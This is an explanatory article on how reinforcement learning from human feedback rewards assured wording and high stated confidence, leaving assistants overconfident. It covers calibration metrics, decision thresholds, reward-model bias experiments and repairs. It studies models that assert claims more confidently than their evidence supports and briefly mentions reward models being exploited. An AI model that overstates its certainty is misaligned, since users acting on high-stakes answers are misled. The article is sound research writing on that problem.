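# Why assistants trained on human feedback are trusted for plausible answers but not for calibrated high-stakes decisions

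## Plausible answers, calibrated confidence and good decisions

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models trained to answer questions and carry out instructions. Part of that training usually relies on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers use those comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF helped turn programs that continue text into products for the general public, because it let developers train for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity that are hard to write down as rules.

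People also ask these assistants about matters where a mistake can do serious harm, such as a drug dose, the meaning of a contract clause, or a change to a running computer system. Whoever acts on the answer needs to know how likely it is to be right, and to weigh that against the harm an error would do when deciding whether to act. An assistant can write answers that readers accept and still be a poor guide to when they should act on them.

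### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models, the largest of which was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material, and then on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of carefully curated data. Pretraining supplies most of the model's knowledge and uses most of the computing power. It produces a base model, which computes a probability for every possible next token and continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, a base model may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both.

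Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model on example prompts with good responses so that it learns to answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic version of this step and the later ones, as used for OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its SFT data had about 13,000 training prompts, and hired labelers wrote the responses. Recent recipes use far more examples. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe from Amazon, used 9 million from public datasets, several of which contain responses generated by other models.

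Human preference enters at the third step. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Each comparison records which answer a contractor preferred but not how likely that answer is to be correct.

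From these comparisons the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). Training fits the numbers so that

probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 raises that chance to 73% for the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 raises it to 88%. Only differences matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The score therefore measures expected approval, and no point on its scale marks an answer as true or false. In OpenAI's tests, reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group 69.6% of the time. Reward models also learn whatever regularities the comparisons contain. *Taming Overconfidence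 in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found one of these, a bias towards high stated confidence, in several reward models.

The last step optimises the assistant against the reward model. The assistant generates an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far any one update can move the model. Leaving aside an optional term that mixes in pretraining text, the quantity to maximise is the average of

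r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant now gives to answer y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave it before this step began. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. It is there because the reward model is only an approximation, and hard optimisation tends to find the answers on which it errs. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to where it began.

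Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. At the optimum of the expression above, an answer's reward equals β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π_ref is the starting model. Substituting this into the formula for preferences cancels the prompt term, so the developer can train the assistant directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes DPO as far simpler to run than reinforcement learning. Both methods use the same training signal, which is a record of which answer somebody preferred.

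Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, its base model, 85% of the time, and training for approval did not make it less truthful. On tasks where the answer should use only the information in the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found invented material in 21% of its outputs, against 41% for GPT-3. Raters often notice errors, so their preferences carry information about accuracy. The problem is the errors they miss, and how sure the assistant sounds when it makes them.

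### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that scores a mathematical answer by comparing it with the known solution, or scores code by running tests on it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes this check as fast, almost free and consistent, with fewer loopholes for the model to exploit than a learned reward. But RLVR only works for tasks with checkable answers, which open-ended advice mostly lacks.

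Many current assistants receive both kinds of training. Chang and colleagues run supervised fine-tuning, then RLVR for reasoning and coding, then several stages for following instructions and using tools, and finally RLHF. They put RLHF last because they consider the preference reward the easiest to exploit and want the model to spend the least time training on it. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%. The model in *GLM-5* (2026) was likewise trained on reasoning with right-or-wrong rewards before a general stage that mixed fixed rules with learned reward models.

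There are exceptions. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing RLVR instead of RLHF because every prompt in the reinforcement learning data had an unambiguous check, and in the largest *K2-Horizon* model, verifiers score the reinforcement learning in all five domains. The leading commercial developers publish much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers but does not specify how much weight the results carry. When a current assistant sounds overconfident, outsiders usually cannot tell from the published record which stage of training is responsible.

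### What calibration and discrimination measure

A plausible answer is one its reader would accept on reading it, whether or not it is correct. Plausibility depends partly on the reader, so a wrong dose may look fine to a patient but absurd to a pharmacist. A preference reward depends on how plausible an answer is, while a verifiable reward depends on whether it is correct. In their standard forms, neither requires the model to give a probability.

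A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Calibration is measured over many claims, so it cannot be judged from a single answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that two models with 90% accuracy "are not interchangeable" if only one of them is less confident when it is wrong. They also checked public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they offer this as an illustration rather than a full survey.

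Researchers usually show calibration with a reliability diagram, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applied to modern classifiers. They sort answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Points on the diagonal mean perfect calibration, and points below it mean overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers fall in each bin.

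Calibration error condenses the diagram into one number. The most common version, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 70 answers, of which 56 (80%) are right, and 60% confidence to 30 answers, of which 18 (60%) are right. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.07. The result depends on where the researcher draws the bins. Because an average can hide one very bad bin, some researchers also report the largest gap for high-risk uses.

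Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a model that overstates them all by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model has an ECE of zero if it gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. However, that model's confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

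Scoring rules measure calibration and discrimination together. For a stated probability p, the Brier score is (p − 1)² if the answer is right and p² if it is wrong, averaged over all answers. The log score, written so that lower is better, is −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the minimum is at p = q. The two rules differ most on wrong answers given with near-certainty. A wrong answer at 99% confidence scores 0.98 on the Brier score, which can never exceed 1, and 4.6 on the log score, which has no upper limit. Either rule can also serve as a training reward.

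ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models, all of which newer releases have since overtaken, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some of the questions had answers that no model could know. Guessing at random among four options, with an honest 25% confidence, earns 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, several of them with reasonable accuracy. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was right on 82.7% of questions and scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right on only 70.5% and scored 0.105, almost level with it. One volunteer is thin evidence about people in general, but the result does show that well-judged confidence can make up for a good deal of missing knowledge on this measure.

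### Two sources of confidence

One of two sources of confidence in a language model is answer probability, the probability that the model's output distribution gives to an answer. For an answer of several tokens, it is the product of their probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 give about 0.65. Long answers therefore receive low values even when every token is likely, and researchers often correct for length. More fundamentally, the probability applies to a particular wording, so "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" split the probability between them even though they make the same claim.

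Stated confidence is what the model outputs, in words or numbers, when asked how sure it is, as in "I am 80% sure". It is generated text, and nothing in the basic design forces it to match the answer probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that either one can be well calibrated while the other is not. A finding about one therefore may not apply to the other. Users normally see only the text, and many commercial services do not expose the underlying probabilities, so stated confidence is often the only measure available.

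### When acting beats abstaining

A calibrated probability becomes a decision only once somebody has put a cost on error. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and abstaining (declining to answer or act) earns 0. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected value of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L.

This is at least zero when p ≥ L/(1 + L). That fraction is the decision threshold, the lowest probability at which acting is at least as good as abstaining. It is 0.5 when L = 1, 0.8 when L = 4, 0.909 when L = 10 and 0.990 when L = 100. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule and shows that the expected loss from choosing wrongly is (1 + L) times the distance between the probability and the threshold. A small error in confidence near the threshold therefore adds little expected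 loss, even if it leads to the wrong choice, but the same choice adds more loss when the probability is far from the threshold.

Abstaining usually has a drawback in practice, because a person then has to take the case or the work is delayed. If abstaining carries a penalty of c points, the threshold falls to (L − c)/(1 + L). With L = 10 and c = 2, it is 0.727. The example below uses c = 0.

### Three assistants with the same accuracy

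In a hypothetical test, three assistants face the same 100 questions, and each would get 80 right if it answered them all. A wrong answer loses 10 points, so the threshold is 0.909, and each assistant answers only when its stated confidence is at least that high.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Log score | Questions answered | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
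| Flat | 80% on all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 95% on all 100 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.183 | 0.64 | 100 | −120 |
| Discriminating | 95% on 60 (57 right), 57.5% on 40 (23 right) | 0 | 0.78 | 0.126 | 0.39 | 60 | +27 |

The flat assistant is perfectly calibrated and abstains on every question. This is the correct policy given the information it has, because answering everything would earn 80 points and lose 200. But it means someone else has to answer all the questions.

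The overconfident assistant answers every question. At 95% confidence, its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points per question, or +45 in all, but its actual score is 80 − 200 = −120. The formula from Wang and colleagues gives the same loss. The true probability of 0.8 is 0.109 below the threshold, so the loss is 11 × 0.109 ≈ 1.2 points per question.

The discriminating assistant would get no more questions right than the other two if it answered them all. It answers only the 60 on which it is confident, gaining 57 points and losing 30 on three errors. It skips the rest, where it would have made 17 of its 20 mistakes.

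With L = 1 the threshold drops to 0.5, all three assistants answer everything, and all three score +60. Someone who tried them on questions where mistakes do little harm would have no reason to choose one over another. The differences appear when errors do more harm. Something similar may hold for real models. Anthropic reports that, on factual questions without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers. Its net score is lower, but by less than the margin of error. A user who gives errors more weight than they have in that score would have more reason to prefer the older model.

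Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as less useful for deployment than calibration because it does not measure whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. They are right that ranking alone cannot show whether an answer's probability of being correct is above or below 0.909. But calibration alone is also of little use. The flat assistant has the same confidence in every answer, so it can only answer all the questions or none. Once L passes 19, the threshold exceeds 0.95 and discrimination no longer helps. The discriminating assistant then abstains on every question too, because even its best group of answers is not reliable enough.

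## How rater preference becomes a reward for sounding sure

A reward model is trained on which answers raters chose, without their reasons. If raters tend to choose answers that sound sure, the model learns to reward sounding sure, whether or not the answer is right.

### From comparisons to scores

Each training example consists of a prompt x, the answer that the rater chose, y_c, and the answer that the rater rejected, y_r. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the logistic formula given earlier assigns to the rater's choice:

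loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, and the change is larger when the model had scored the other answer higher.

Raters often disagree about similar pairs. Suppose a share q of them picks one kind of answer over another, and the reward model scores the first kind higher by d. The average loss is −q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln σ(−d). Its derivative is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = q, which means d = ln(q/(1 − q)). The reward model therefore learns a score difference equal to the log odds of the raters' choice.

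Suppose raters compare two answers that differ only in assurance, such as "The bridge opened in 1932" and "I think the bridge opened in 1932, but I'm not certain", and cannot check the date. If they choose the surer answer 65% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. The 65% is invented, but raters' preferences about style can be that strong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time.

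### When asserting pays

Raters do catch some errors and mark them down. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detected error costs 2 units of reward and that hedging avoids this cost. If a claim has probability p of being right and raters detect a share d of errors, asserting the claim instead of hedging changes the expected reward by

0.62 − 2d(1 − p).

For a claim that is 60% likely to be right, the gain in expected reward from stating it flatly is 0.62 − 0.8d, where d is the share of errors that raters detect. The assistant is therefore rewarded more for stating the claim flatly whenever raters detect fewer than about 77% of errors.

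The same formula gives the lowest probability of being right at which asserting increases the expected reward, 1 − 0.31/d. This is 69% if raters catch every error and 38% if they catch half. If they catch fewer than 31%, asserting always increases the expected reward. The calculation leaves out the harm that an error does to the user. To match the threshold of 0.909 in the earlier example of three assistants, a detected error would have to reduce the reward by 6.8 units if raters caught every error, and by 13.6 if they caught half. Raters are also likely to catch few errors when the consequences appear only after the rating.

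### How people treat hedged answers

The evidence that human raters prefer text that sounds sure is weaker than the example assumes. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes a search of four preference datasets for hedges, such as "I'm not certain", and emphatic phrases, such as "I'm sure". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and raters picked hedged text 9% less often than plain text. But they also picked plain text 9% more often than emphatic text, so the style they rewarded most was the plain statement.

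These differences are small, and wording may not explain all of them, because hedged answers may also be worse. The incentive to sound sure shrinks quickly as raters' preference for surer answers weakens. If raters chose the surer answer 55% of the time, it would gain only 0.20 in reward, and asserting the 60% claim would increase expected reward only if raters missed more than three quarters of errors.

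Raters' dislike of hedging may disappear when they can check the answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), human judges who had the reference answer marked answers as correct or incorrect. They were right on 87.3% of plain answers, 87.3% of emphatic ones and 87.0% of hedged ones. The test used only 100 questions, and its judges assessed correctness, whereas RLHF raters say which answer is better.

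When people cannot easily check an answer, a hedge can lower their approval of right and wrong answers alike. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which hedges placed only on an AI partner's wrong turns cut acceptance of those turns from 59% to 34%. A second version placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, and 69% of them fell on wrong turns. On the correct turns that were hedged, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%, although the overall differences in this version were not statistically significant. If acceptance were the reward, even hedges that rightly warned people would lower the model's reward.

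Reward models can exaggerate a slight rater preference. *Relying on the Unreliable* also reports scores from an open reward model trained on the same four datasets. Responses to questions about capital cities scored an average of 4.03 when worded plainly, 0.82 when emphatic and −1.86 when hedged. Under the logistic formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording corresponds to a prediction that raters would choose the plain version 99.7% of the time. Short trivia responses leave little to score except wording, but the predicted preference is still far stronger than the slight one in the training data.

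### The same answer with a different confidence score

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models favour high stated confidence regardless of the answer. They used RewardBench, which has about 3,000 prompts, each with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") answer. They added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. One of the four conditions had no scores attached and served as the baseline.

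The table shows results for ArmoRM (a reward model used with PPO), Tulu 2 DPO (an assistant whose probabilities imply a reward), and the Llama 3 reward model that the researchers later repaired. The percentages exclude ties.

| Condition | What the percentage counts | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO | Llama 3 reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Rejected answer scored higher | 8% | 25% | 17% |
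| Chosen answer, high against low confidence | High-confidence copy scored higher | 97% | 60% | 97% |
| Rejected answer, high against low confidence | High-confidence copy scored higher | 87% | 59% | 94% |
| Low confidence on chosen, high on rejected | Rejected answer scored higher | 59% | 36% | 52% |

A preference for high confidence is reasonable on the better answer, but it was almost as strong on the worse answer, where it is a fault. Just swapping the confidence scores raised the share of pairs in which ArmoRM ranked the worse answer first from 8% to more than half.

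The experiment does not show where the bias comes from. Leng and colleagues note that reward-model training data generally lack explicit confidence scores, so most raters had never compared a response marked "Confidence: 9" with one marked "Confidence: 2". The reward models may have generalised from a preference for assured wording, or the bias may come from the language models they were built on.

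The researchers also compared models before and after RLHF. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, two models gave a wide spread of confidence scores after supervised fine-tuning. Their counterparts trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

The paper concludes that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but its results are mixed. They cover Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. PPO lowered calibration error in 13 of these 24 comparisons and raised it in 11. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, got worse in 15.

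Some of the improvement came from better answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PPO raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B with step-by-step reasoning from 54.8% to 73.9%, and calibration error fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which is 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. The error would then have fallen because accuracy rose while confidence was already near its maximum.

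A control run tests the mechanism more directly. Ordinary PPO training did not ask for confidence scores, so the reward model rarely had any to score. In the control run, the researchers asked for confidence scores in a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the unrepaired reward model. Calibration error was higher than after ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons for Llama3-8B and 6 of 12 for Mistral-7B, so the effect does not appear in every model.

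### Two repairs

The first repair, PPO-M, changes the reward model. The researchers fine-tuned it on high-confidence and low-confidence copies of each chosen and rejected answer. Leaving out the prompt, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(r(y_c, high) − r(y_c, low)) − ln σ(r(y_r, low) − r(y_r, high)).

The first term rewards high confidence on the chosen answer, and the second rewards low confidence on the rejected one. After this training, the Llama 3 reward model scored the high-confidence copy of a rejected answer higher in 38% of cases, down from 94%. With no scores attached, it ranked the answers about as well as before.

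PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its output. It removes the stated confidence from the response, scores what is left to get r̂, and compares that with a running average r̄ of recent scores. The reward is then

r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 above average earns a bonus of 0.8 if it comes with 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it comes with 10%. For an answer that scores 1 below average, the signs reverse.

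Leng and colleagues found that PPO-M lowered Llama3-8B's calibration error on GSM8K by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with the control run. Compared with ordinary PPO, the gains were 6.57 and 3.11 points. PPO-M had lower calibration error than ordinary PPO in 23 of 24 comparisons, and PPO-C had lower error in all 24. Both methods scored close to ordinary PPO on two tests of general assistant ability. A version for DPO, tested on Mistral-7B, lowered calibration error in 11 of 12 comparisons.

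Even after the repair, the models' confidence was a poor indicator of which answers were wrong. AUROC ranged from 0.49, no better than chance, to 0.70. After PPO-M, Llama3-8B got 12% of GSM8K problems right when it had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, and its calibration error was 0.84.

The formulas suggest one reason. The PPO-C bonus is linear in s, so it is largest at 100% confidence when the model can expect an above-average score, and at zero confidence otherwise. Unlike a proper scoring rule, it never makes an intermediate confidence, such as 70%, the best one to report. Neither repair uses correct answers. Both reward confidence in answers that the reward model or the raters rate highly, so a wrong answer they rate highly would earn more with high confidence.

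These experiments used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and expressed confidence as a number appended to an answer, which assistants don't usually do. They show how a reward can favour confidence, but they did not test current commercial systems, whose reward models outsiders cannot inspect.

### Hedged wording in newer reward models and model judges

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models, including one that led a public ranking of such models. They compared the scores the models gave to "The answer is …" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and academic subjects. They argue that a sound reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last.

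All five models departed from this order. When the correct answer was hedged, the models ranked it above a wrong one less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. When both versions were wrong, the models usually scored the direct one higher. The top-ranked model did so in about 98% of cases on academic questions. The exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged version higher in 63% of cases on one general-knowledge dataset.

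Fein and colleagues easily removed much of this bias. They averaged the difference between a reward model's internal activations on hedged and direct answers, then subtracted the activations' component along that average difference before the model computed its score. The average penalty for hedging almost vanished, and accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

A similar correction for attached confidence labels (low, medium or high) had mixed results. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The second model had apparently been using the labels somewhat effectively before the correction. The researchers did not train assistants on the corrected rewards, so any benefit to users is unknown.

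Developers also use language models in place of people to compare answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested five such judges, all now old models. Like the human judges, they had the reference answer, but hedging still changed their verdicts. When correct answers written by GPT-4 were hedged, the share that GPT-4o judged correctly fell from 92.7% to 73.7%, and the share for the small Llama-3-8B fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo's share rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. Emphatic wording also lowered scores in most cases, though by less than hedging, so plain statements are again the safest style. A developer who replaces human raters with such judges could strengthen the penalty on hedging.

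### A taste for vagueness

One finding seems to conflict with this. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to 100 research questions to make many general claims instead of a few specific ones. The four reward models they tested favoured the vague versions more than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on over half of the pairs. Three commercial models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, also leaned towards the vague versions.

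Vagueness in this sense is different from hedging. "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being" expresses no doubt, but it is hard to prove wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less for that reason. In the formula above, vagueness lowers the share of errors that raters detect and keeps the 0.62 for assurance. A vague answer therefore avoids the penalty for error, but it gives the reader little to act on and, unlike a hedge, no warning that the claim may be wrong.

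### The "polite liar" argument

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues against this kind of reward on philosophical grounds. A speaker who states something flatly implies that they are in a position to know it, and listeners rely on that. RLHF rewards whatever satisfies the listener, so the assistant learns to make flat statements whether or not it has grounds for them. DeVilling compares the result to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without regard for its truth. As a remedy, DeVilling proposes that an assertion should carry no more force than its evidence supports.

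On this view, calibrated internal confidence is not enough. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right, but writes "The answer is X" every time. Its confidence is calibrated, but readers cannot tell from the text that three in ten answers are wrong. The same problem arises with any assistant whose users see only its text.

RLHF gives a model some push towards truth because raters penalise the errors they notice, as InstructGPT's lower rate of invented material suggests. The strength of that push depends on how many errors raters catch. DeVilling therefore overstates the case in writing that truth "carries no gradient" in the reward, meaning that training gives the model no push towards it. The paper offers no data of its own, and human preference data show that raters dislike hedging less than DeVilling assumes.

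DeVilling's proposed measure divides the average force of a model's assertions by the average strength of their evidence, with 1 as the ideal. DeVilling acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to measure the strength of evidence well. Even with perfect measurements, a model could score 1 by overstating half its claims and understating the other half, so force and evidence have to be compared claim by claim. The suggested wording rules, which call for flat assertion above 90% confidence and explicit qualifiers between 60% and 80%, also don't account for how harmful an error would be. If a wrong answer does 100 times as much harm as a right one does good, an answer is worth acting on only when it is at least 99.0% likely to be right, yet under these rules the model would still flatly assert a claim that is 95% likely to be right.

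## What optimisation does to a model's probabilities

Reward models that give higher scores to assured wording and high stated confidence are one source of overconfidence. Reinforcement learning would be another even if style did not affect the scores and the better answer always scored higher, because it makes high-scoring answers more probable without requiring their new probability to match how often they are right.

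### The optimum under the penalty

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective given earlier, average reward minus a penalty for drift, is

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))],

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the starting model and the trained model give to answer y, and the sum runs over all possible answers. To find the maximum, consider the distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

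where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the first expression cancels π₀ and leaves

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π*(y)).

Training cannot change Z. The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from π*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The maximum is therefore at π = π*, where an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β).

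With two answers, Z cancels from the ratio:

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Suppose A starts at 60% and B at 40%, giving odds of 1.5, and A scores 1 higher. With β = 0.5, optimisation multiplies these odds by e² ≈ 7.4, and A rises to about 92%. With β = 0.2, the factor is e⁵ ≈ 148, and A rises to about 99.6%. If A is still right only 60% of the time on questions like this one, the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 32 points in the first case and 40 in the second. This overconfidence appears even though the reward model correctly gives the higher score to the answer more likely to be right.

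The same formula amplifies raters' preferences. A reward model learns the log odds of the raters' choices, so if 65% of raters prefer an unhedged statement to a hedged one, training multiplies the odds of the unhedged statement by (0.65/0.35)^(1/β). With β = 0.2, a model that started out using each wording half the time would end up using the unhedged one 96% of the time.

Some of this distortion is reversible. If the reward gap is the same on every question, all the log odds shift by the same amount, so the confidence values stay in the same order and a developer can correct them by rescaling. If the gap instead depends on something unrelated to correctness, such as polish, the order can change. An answer that starts at 80% and has no reward advantage stays at 80%, while one that starts at 60% with an advantage of 1 rises to 92% (β = 0.5). The less reliable answer now has the higher confidence,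 and no order-preserving rescaling can reverse that. Calibration error rises in both cases, but only the change in order is sure to affect AUROC.

In practice, training stops well short of the optimum, and what a model learns on training prompts carries over imperfectly to new ones, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

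Pretraining does not push a model towards certainty in this way, because its loss is the log score on the token that came next, which is a proper scoring rule. If 60% of similar texts continue with A, the model minimises its expected loss by giving A a probability of 60%.

A base model learns to match the frequencies of text, but that doesn't explain why its confidence should match how often its whole answers are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025) proposes a mechanism. Suppose a model gives its leading answer 70% on a group of questions and is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that answer's probability on those questions would reduce the loss, and the adjustment is simple enough that long pretraining should already have made it. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce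 the loss. It assumes that real training finds these adjustments, which is plausible only if the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing.

Both the adjustments in this theorem and the RLHF optimum multiply an answer's probability by an exponential factor. Pretraining would use such a factor to reduce the loss on real text, whereas RLHF uses it to raise the reward.

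To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 such evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones. Many of the assistants were overconfident. But base models were underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples.

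### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Using a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, OpenAI compared the probabilities the model gave to options A, B, C and D with how often options given those probabilities were correct. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched these frequencies, with a calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, which ended with PPO, the error was 0.074.

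The plots cover all four options, including those the model considered unlikely. If the error is an average over all of them, a figure as low as 0.074 is compatible with serious overconfidence in the chosen answer. A model that put its entire probability on one option and got 85% of questions right would score 0.075. The plots also compare the model only before and after post-training, so they can't separate the effect of PPO from that of the supervised fine-tuning that preceded it.

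Answer probabilities still became better calibrated from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports results for both models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability.

### The objection that a choice is not a report

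In an online forum dispute over what the GPT-4 plots mean, one reader objected that a useful assistant should not give answers in proportion to their chances of being right. If A is 80% likely to be right and B 20%, a user wants to hear "A", or better "probably A", every time. On this view, the trained model's probability for an answer measures how likely the model is to give that answer, and no longer how likely the answer is to be right. The model may still hold information about its chances of being right and provide it when asked.

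Optimisation can sharpen a model's probabilities even when the reward is not flawed. Suppose a model cannot tell a set of questions apart, and A is the right answer to 60% of them and B to 40%. Always answering A gets 60% right, while answering A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gets only 52% right (0.6² + 0.4²). A perfectly accurate grader that scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0 would give A an average advantage of 0.2 over B. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.05, that is enough to raise the model's probability of answering A from 60% to 98.8%.

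Other participants were more concerned. One replied that it would still be better to use a reward that made the two kinds of probability match, because this would give the model a direct incentive to be calibrated. Another noticed that GPT-4's probabilities after training were much better calibrated between 10% and 40% than between 60% and 90%, which a simple switch to the more likely answer does not explain. A third suspected that the training was writing false information into the model's memory.

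### Asking the model instead

If a model's belief survives optimisation, its stated confidence might be better calibrated than its answer probability. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in five assistants trained with RLHF, using trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and questions built around common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Most of the assistants did not expose their probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. To get stated confidence, they asked for either one guess or four, with the probability that each was right.

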